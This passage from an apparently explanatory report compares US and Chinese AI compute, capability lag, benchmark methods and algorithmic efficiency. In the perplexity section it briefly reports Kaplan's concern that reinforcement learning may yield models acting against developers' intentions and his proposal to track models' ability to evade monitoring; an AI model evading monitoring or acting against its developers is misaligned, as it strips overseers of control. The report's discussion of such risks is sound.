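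On this count the American lead is 13 to 1, but including smuggled chips raises China's total by more than half and reduces the lead to 8.4 to 1. Epoch AI compared evidence of chips leaving legitimate channels with evidence of chips for sale inside China. Its median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The American total stays the same because these chips do not come out of the hyperscalers' holdings.

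The chips China rents are harder to count. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calls the amount unknown but calculates that renting even a modest share of the American cloud could be raising China's computing power by over 60 per cent. An increase of 60 per cent over China's official stock would be about 0.7 million H100-equivalents. This capacity must be subtracted from the US total and added to China's, because two customers cannot use the same capacity at once.

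| What counts as China's | China (million H100-equivalents) | United States (million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips officially owned | 1.2 | 15.6 | 13 to 1 |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.9 | 15.6 | 8.4 to 1 |
| Plus rented chips | 2.6 | 14.9 | 5.8 to 1 |

The last row depends on guesses. Even if King's illustration is exactly right, the ratio ranges from 6.7 at the low end of the smuggling estimate to 4.2 at the high end. The American column is also rough, because it leaves out smaller cloud companies and xAI and includes chips that the hyperscalers rent to customers in Europe and elsewhere.

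Newer evidence on smuggling points towards the upper part of the range. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts of smuggled chips would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, twice Epoch AI's median. But the article was published in December 2026, so its total may include almost a year more of smuggling than Epoch AI's.

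Most published ratios are consistent with this account. The customs data give about 7 to 1, close to the count that includes smuggled chips. *America and China*, a November 2026 essay by Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency, also puts the US lead at about 7 to 1, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at 9 to 1. The highest ratio is King's projection for 2026, in which China owns less than 5 per cent as much computing power as America, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. That projection covers only ownership, and it is for a later year, when purchases by American companies had pulled further ahead. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than China's official and smuggled stock combined at the end of 2025.

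A reasonable estimate is therefore that the United States has between 6 and 9 times as much computing power available as China, and this range is the better guide to what Chinese developers can do today. Counting only what companies openly own, the US lead is 13 to 1 or more. That ratio better indicates what Chinese developers could keep if the United States stopped smuggling and cut off their access to its cloud services.

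### What rated speed leaves out

All of these ratios use rated speed, but large training runs typically reach only 30 to 50 per cent of it. Two clusters with the same rating can therefore differ in useful output by a factor of 1.7. If every Chinese cluster ran at the bottom of that range and every American one at the top, a rated US lead of 8.4 to 1 would be 14 to 1 in useful output. No survey has measured utilisation across either country, and the resulting uncertainty is as large as the uncertainty about smuggling.

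Memory and networking explain much of the lost speed. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so faster arithmetic helps little if the memory cannot keep up. In training, thousands of chips must exchange results after every step, and the slowest connection can hold up all of them. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its rated computing power, counted in operations per second, grew only 2.6-fold.

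The error also varies with the task, so no single conversion into H100-equivalents can be right for every use. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compared Nvidia's Blackwell chips with the older H200. It estimated that Blackwell clusters had a 1.5-fold advantage in training, which a buyer of H200s could make up by spending 50 per cent more. The two were nearly equal for many kinds of inference, but Blackwell's advantage reached fivefold for the work that suits it best.

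Software probably widens the American lead beyond what the ratings show. In Epoch AI's ownership data, Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the largest source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed. Yet an earlier Epoch AI analysis found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia chips, even though the specifications of Chinese hardware had been catching up. Developers who can choose seem to get more from Nvidia chips than from Chinese chips with the same rated speed. Their preference for Nvidia is only indirect evidence of this, because habit and the cost of rewriting software would also keep a company with its old supplier. The preference may also weaken as Huawei's tools improve.

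### What one laboratory can gather

A national total includes chips used to recommend videos or answer customers' questions, and chips still in warehouses. But a developer needs a large amount of computing power under its own control to build a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each of five American developers was using at the end of 2025, whoever owned the chips. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and xAI, now part of SpaceX, 0.6 million. These estimates have wide uncertainty ranges, especially for Google and Meta, which do not disclose how they divide their chips between frontier research and other uses. Google DeepMind could easily have had more than OpenAI.

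Anthropic's fleet was about as large as all the computing power that Chinese firms officially owned. If five Chinese developers had split the entire official and smuggled stock equally, each would have had about 370,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than OpenAI had a year earlier. The real figure must have been well below that, since Chinese companies also need chips for their cloud customers and everyday services.

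AI developers use much of their computing power for experiments to find better methods. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between serving users and research, which includes training. In 2024, most of its research computing power went to experiments rather than final training runs. Small experiments can mislead, as Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size did, so it helps to be able to repeat them at larger scale. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. A laboratory with a tenth as much computing power would have to choose a few ideas to test at that scale.

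The Institute for Progress's *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (December 2026) projects a US lead in computing power of about 10 to 1 between the top five laboratories in each country and about 8 to 1 in national use. The wider gap between laboratories suggests that American computing power is somewhat more concentrated among frontier developers than China's. The rental market helps American developers gather this capacity. For example, SpaceX now rents part of its computing power to Anthropic and Google.

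Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. The objection has some force, because at the end of 2025 China's official and smuggled chips together came to 1.9 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI was using. A single national project could in theory have matched the best-equipped American laboratory, but would still have had less than a third of the computing power of the five American developers combined.

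Pooling would yield less usable computing power than the chips' combined total. The project would have to combine Huawei and Nvidia chips, which run different software, across many sites that are not linked by the kind of network that connects chips within a data centre. Horinger, one of the largest sites, had less computing power in November 2026 than OpenAI's whole fleet had at the end of 2023. Separate experiments could run at separate sites without much difficulty, so pooling would help research more than it would help a single giant training run. Pooling would also take chips away from the companies that now use them to serve customers, which would slow the spread of AI through the rest of China's economy.

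## How is model capability measured, and how far behind is China?

The United States has perhaps six to nine times as much computing power available as China, but its best models are only months ahead. Estimates published in 2026 put China's capability lag, the time between the best American model reaching a level of capability and the best Chinese model reaching it, at four to nine months. Other comparisons from the same year show the two countries almost equal. Researchers disagree because they use different tests and different ways of converting a gap in scores into a length of time.

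### Merging many tests into one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and most stop being useful within a few years. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 later reached 86.4 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93. MMLU is now saturated, meaning that the leading models all score too close to the maximum for the results to separate them.

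The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by merging nearly forty benchmarks into one scale. It relies on item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who sat different papers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a simple version of the same method. In the version that CAISI (2026) describes, the probability that a model solves a task is:

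p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and a model whose ability is one unit higher succeeds 73 per cent of the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once.

Models can be placed on the same scale even if they take different tests. Suppose models A and B take an easy test, while B and C take a hard one. B's two results indicate how much harder the second test is, so A and C can be compared. The method can therefore estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks, as hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

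Epoch AI's capability index uses arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, set at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The highest score so far is 174, which Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. Every model that has led the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

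### Turning points into months

To convert a gap in points into time, a researcher divides it by the speed at which the frontier is rising. Epoch AI put that speed at 14 points a year from September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

In Epoch AI's scores up to December 2025, the best American model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 154.0, and the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at 145.3. At six months for every 7 points, the gap of 8.7 points comes to about seven and a half months.

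The calculated lag depends on the date, because the frontier moves in jumps. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. The model scored 145.1 and the best American model scored 150.3, a lag of four and a half months. Google released Gemini 3 Pro twelve days later, and the lag grew to nearly eight months, although the Chinese model had not changed.

Another way to measure the lag is to find the date when an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. Exact matches are rare, so scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes using either the American model just above the Chinese one, which underestimates the lag, or the one just below, which overestimates it. For Kimi K2 Thinking, these are OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), so the lag was between 6.7 and 7.2 months. scaling01 prefers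 to fit a smooth line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2 Thinking, 142.8 to 147.0, corresponds to a lag of six to nearly ten months behind Gemini 3 Pro. On Anthropic's own version of the index, o3 scores 149, compared with about 147 on Epoch AI's, a difference equivalent to nearly two months of lag.

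For 2026, the best evidence on this scale concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average. They measured the lag at four months, whereas 8 points would take almost seven months at 14 points a year. The lag is shorter mainly because progress has sped up. The top score rose by about 20 points between November 2025 and November 2026, and at that rate 8 points takes less than five months. Progress also sped up in April 2024, when the index began to rise almost twice as fast as before, according to Epoch AI.

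The open-weight gap is a reasonable proxy for China's lag, since the strongest open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese. If anything, it overstates that lag, because some Chinese developers keep their best models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max.

If progress at the frontier speeds up, a country that stays six months behind falls further behind in capability scores, and so in what its models can do.

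### What American government testers found

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Its staff download a Chinese model's weights, run the model on rented servers and give it the same tasks as American models. They first reproduce some of the developer's published results to check that they set the model up correctly.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it about eight months behind the frontier, on a par with GPT-5. CAISI scores models on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 per cent of the time.

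According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models that were only about two months old. DeepSeek's assessment differs from CAISI's mainly in the choice of tests. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them were not public. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing faults in real software, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, they scored 44 and 60 per cent respectively.

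A Chinese model that came out in June did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The gap varied enormously from test to test:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 (%) | Best American model tested (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | 97.8 | 98.7 (GPT-5.5) |
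| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 (GPT-5.5) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 89.6 (Mythos Preview) |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 (GPT-5.5) |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks from known flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 (Mythos Preview) |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 (Mythos Preview) |

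The mathematics test is saturated. Z.ai supplied a special prompt for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without it, so the prompt's wording affected the scores more than the difference between the countries did.

CAISI has a stake in the results. When NIST announced CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, it quoted the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that the report made clear "that American AI dominates". But choosing the tests in advance limits the room for bias, and CAISI has also published results that favour China. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Chinese developers have since released newer models. In late July the British and American institutes published a joint study of one of these, Kimi K3, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*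 (2026).

### Why user votes show almost no gap

Some websites rank models by showing visitors two answers from unnamed models and asking which is better. Each model gets a rating R, which goes up when it wins, and the ratings predict the outcome of the next vote:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, used ratings of this kind and found the top American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the top Chinese one, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. In November, Dan Wang's essay in Freedom Frequency put the American lead at six to nine months, which could be consistent with the Index's figure because it measures the gap in time rather than in ratings.

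A percentage difference between two ratings means very little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If the leader has a rating of 1,500 and its rival is 2.7 per cent lower, the formula predicts that the leader will win about 56 per cent of votes. Adding 1,000 to both ratings would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing that prediction. The ECI has the same property. Qwen3-Max's score at the end of 2025 was less than 6 per cent below Gemini 3 Pro's, but the difference amounted to a lag of more than seven months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap in October at around 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record. Stanford's figure had been lower six months earlier, so the newspaper was probably using a different measure.

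Voters also mostly ask everyday questions, which good models from either country can answer, so their votes often depend on tone or layout. Few voters can check a difficult proof or run a long program, the tasks on which the models differ most. User votes are therefore poor evidence about the frontier, but they are good evidence of whether a Chinese chatbot could replace an American one for ordinary customers, which matters a great deal for exports.

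Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark by training it on tasks that resemble the test, and published questions may end up in the training data by accident. Both would make Chinese models look better on public tests than on private ones, which is the pattern CAISI found for software. But tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because GLM-5.2 was more than 30 points behind on ExploitBench and the hacking puzzles, which are also public. The tests with the widest gaps all require the model to carry out many steps in a row without losing track of the task.

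### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures this ability directly. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon is therefore unreliable on ten-hour tasks, since it fails about half of them.

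*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR on 20 November 2026, reported that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, from about one hour in March 2025. It put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, a model six months behind the frontier would have a horizon of about eight and a half hours, and one eight months behind would have about six. A six-month lag can therefore separate a model that handles a day's work from one that handles half a week's. These figures assume that Chinese models trail by as much on long tasks as they do overall, but CAISI's software results suggest that they may trail by more.

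### A present estimate

The evidence supports a lag of four to eight months for publicly available Chinese models. Epoch AI's open-weight comparison gives four months, CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro gives eight, and the estimate for GLM-5.2 falls in between. Wang's range of six to nine months is slightly more favourable to the United States. Wang and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) both attribute part of China's progress to distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, discusses a forecast that the lag may grow to as much as nine months as export controls tighten.

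These figures exclude unreleased models. OpenAI has published a measurement of an internal model that is well ahead of GPT-6.2, and Anthropic has done the same for a system that only its staff use. The best American models are therefore more capable than the public ones. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, but outsiders know less about them, so nobody can say whether China's lag in unreleased models is longer or shorter than its lag in public ones. The lag in unreleased models matters most for research, because a laboratory can use a model internally for months before selling access to it.

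### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 the leading American laboratories began to argue over a different yardstick. They wanted a shared measure of progress so that they could agree to slow down, and such a measure might also help to compare countries. On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next, then over N tokens:

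loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. A lower perplexity is better. The loss is the quantity that Kaplan and colleagues plotted in 2020.

Pachocki argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that the other methods mainly harness it. OpenAI also published its own results, which companies rarely do. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured them on its internal source code, where GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable AI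 may become relative to people, and to pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check.

The advantage of perplexity over counting training compute is that it also captures improvements in method, but it covers only the first stage of training. According to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models improved enormously. The loss has been falling quickly again since GPT-5.3.

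Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 experiment and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's own loss curve appears for the first time. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a weak basis for a limit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the ECI:

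| Model | Loss, as OpenAI measures it | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their loss is almost identical. At 14 points a year, that gap represents more than a year and a half of progress. It comes from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

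凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises two further objections from Kaplan. A company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, and so avoid the limit with almost no drawback. A limit on pre-training alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Kaplan would track loss alongside capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

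Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 in 2025. Training compute would therefore be a misleading measure of capability too, although Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures the blind spot by comparing open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pre-trained models predicted text equally well. Their ECI scores still rose 52 per cent as fast as those at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If closed models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity could at best halve the speed of progress.

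Comparing American and Chinese models by loss is difficult for practical reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different private data and in different units, so even their two curves cannot be compared point by point. Anyone can measure the perplexity of a Chinese open-weight model on any text, but a comparison would require the American companies to run their closed models on the same text and publish the results.

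## How far can better algorithms make up for fewer chips?

American laboratories have about ten times the computing power of their Chinese rivals, yet the best Chinese models are only four to eight months behind. AI has been advancing fast enough to cover a tenfold computing gap in about a year, which explains much of why the lag is so short. The rest of the explanation is how Chinese developers get better methods. They invent some and read about others, and American companies accuse them of copying more from American models.

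### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. It rises when developers find a better network design, training procedure or set of training data. Researchers measure the rise by the compute it saves, so a method that reaches an old score with half the FLOP is twice as efficient. Effective compute combines hardware and method:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

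Efficiency is measured relative to the methods of a reference year. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods four times as efficient as those of 2023, the run's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 terms.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the best-known estimate of how fast efficiency rises. They collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss:

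L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues treated better methods as if they enlarged N and D by a fixed percentage each year, then estimated the percentages that best fitted the results. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency grows about 2.8-fold a year. Growth in physical compute contributed more to progress over the period than better methods did.

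Newer estimates are mostly higher and vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the rate at about ninefold a year among the models with the best methods, with a range of three to 40. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by tracking only the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now guesses tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of two to 50. Ho also concedes that one of the earlier estimates wrongly assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. None fully covers post-training, because developers disclose too little about the compute they use for it.

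### What a tenfold gap is worth in months

Suppose a Chinese laboratory has a tenth of an American laboratory's compute and equally good methods. If efficiency multiplies by g each year, better methods alone will let the Chinese laboratory match the American one's present model after:

months = 12 × ln 10 / ln g

If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a tenfold gain in effective compute takes 25 months. A Chinese laboratory can also add hardware. If the compute used in Chinese training runs grows fivefold a year, as it has in frontier runs since 2020, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the same gain takes ten months.

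| Efficiency gain per year | Months to offset a tenfold gap, methods alone | Months if compute also grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 | 12 |
| 3-fold | 25 | 10 |
| 10-fold | 12 | 7 |
| 60-fold | 7 | 5 |

If algorithmic efficiency grows three- to tenfold a year, a tenfold gap in compute equals seven to ten months of progress, slightly more than the lag that testers measure. Chinese developers could be this close without better methods than the Americans. The gap between final training runs may also be smaller than tenfold, because American laboratories use much of their compute to serve customers and run experiments.

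The result depends heavily on how fast compute grows. Ho notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. If hardware contributes less, the lag is closer to the longer waits in the middle column. The lag would also lengthen if American compute kept growing fivefold a year while Chinese compute only doubled, since a tenfold gap would become 25-fold within a year.

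Better methods do not let the Chinese laboratory overtake the American one, because the American laboratory uses them too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations, and the available methods turn those operations into performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

As hardware gets cheaper and methods improve, a fixed level of performance costs less to reach. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The same improvements raise the performance that a fixed budget can buy, which they call the performance effect. Smaller developers therefore reach capabilities they once could not afford, while the biggest spenders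 reach new ones.

The value of the remaining lead depends on the task. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one would add little. Pilz and colleagues expect even a small advantage to bring disproportionate rewards in direct competition, such as trading. A country with slightly older models could still translate documents well, but might find software flaws later than its opponent.

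### Improvements that need scale

In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone benefits equally from better methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that developers with more compute benefit more. They changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, while Ho and colleagues' rate implied a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

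Gundlach and colleagues then compared designs at increasing scales. Today's language models use the Transformer, which replaced the LSTM after 2017. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiment, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 352-fold gain from this switch and a further 3.7-fold gain from Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on model size. Smaller improvements brought the total gain to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

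If this research is right, a country cannot make up for a shortage of chips just by copying algorithms from the leaders' papers. Between the two scales in the experiment, the Transformer's advantage grew about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, so a laboratory with a tenth of a rival's compute would gain much less from switching to it. That laboratory would also have more trouble discovering such methods, because they look unimpressive in small experiments. But the large-scale figures are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Chinese developers also already use the Transformer at very large scale, so their disadvantage would lie in finding and exploiting the next such design.

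Much of the measured gain may come from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models on different combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, training was 12 times as efficient with the newest data as with the oldest, and 3.7 times as efficient with the newest design as with the oldest. Together, newer data and designs multiplied efficiency by only 1.57 a year. The runs were tiny by frontier standards, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models. They also point out that many design improvements were valuable because they made very large training runs possible. Any laboratory can download the public collections used in the study, unlike the data that companies buy or generate for themselves.

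Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They attributed 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to training compute. Methods mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold. These results are consistent with followers being able to match old capabilities with little compute but needing more chips to reach new ones. However, the researchers counted only parameters and training tokens, which leaves out most of the gains from reinforcement learning. The latest frontier model they included was GPT-4.5, which scores well below the reasoning model o3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

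### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3 and reported a training cost of $5.576 million. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying the total of 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

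The report states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying a cluster, because it is a rental price for one training run. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open American model, shows how much computing experiments can take. To choose one setting for one stage of post-training, the model's developers tried four values, running each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That used about 37,000 chip-hours, seven times what DeepSeek reported for all of V3's post-training.

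V3 was still an efficient model. It is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts, only a few of which process each token, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens, at six operations per active parameter per token, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama 3's total. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard scaling formulas to V3 and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported, so V3's efficiency was consistent with the known relationship between compute and model size.

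The saving was also in line with the general trend. IAPS describes DeepSeek's V3 as matching GPT-4, from 2023, at roughly a tenth of the training cost, partly because of better chips. A tenfold saving over the 21 months between the two models is about 3.7-fold a year, well within the range of estimates for the whole field. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did. Several larger companies scored higher, including Microsoft at 60.5 times, although small models like many of Microsoft's tend to do well on this measure.

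### What Chinese laboratories have published since

DeepSeek has continued to publish its methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule, training it took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. DeepSeek used its efficiency gains to build a bigger model rather than to use fewer chips. It estimated that V4 was about three to six months behind the best American models on reasoning tests.

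V4's main advance was in how efficiently it runs. A language model stores results about the text it has already read in a KV cache, so that it does not have to process all of it again for each new word. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27 per cent as much computation per new token as its predecessor, and 10 per cent as much cache. In September, DeepSeek cut the cache further, to about a quarter of its size in the smaller version of V4 (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). The cache occupies high-bandwidth memory, which China struggles to obtain, so a smaller cache lets each chip serve more users.

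Before post-training, V4.1-Flash roughly matched V4 Pro with a third of the parameters and, by DeepSeek's count, a quarter of the active parameters. It uses 8 billion active parameters when processing input and 16 billion when generating output. At the higher figure, pre-training on 45 trillion tokens would take about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of V4 Pro's total. DeepSeek attributes the improvement partly to better data. For post-training, it reports more automatically generated tasks and larger-scale reinforcement learning, but no new algorithm.

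Other Chinese developers have reported small training budgets too. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists MiniMax's M1, whose reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost about $530,000. This figure leaves out pre-training, which DeepSeek's figure for V3 includes.

### Does scarcity foster innovation?

After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, John Villasenor wrote for the Brookings Institution that "Scarcity fosters innovation." He argued that American controls were pushing Chinese companies to develop efficient training methods, and that China would have both these methods and plentiful hardware once it could make its own advanced chips.

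IAPS agrees that the controls have led some Chinese companies to concentrate on efficiency, but denies that having less compute is an advantage overall. IAPS argues that if it were, universities, which have few chips, would produce a growing share of new methods, but they are becoming less important. Developers, including DeepSeek with V4, also use efficiency gains to train larger models and serve more people, so their demand for chips keeps rising.

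The evidence supports a limited version of Villasenor's claim. Scarcity seems to influence which problems Chinese researchers work on more than how much they discover. A company short of memory has a strong reason to compress its cache, and DeepSeek has done so repeatedly. But American developers also run short of chips, save money when their models run faster, and can read DeepSeek's papers.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) goes further and calls algorithmic improvements "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", because finding them takes experiments that use compute. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and campaigns for tighter controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues' results offer some independent support, at least for methods whose benefits appear only at scale.

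### How know-how spreads

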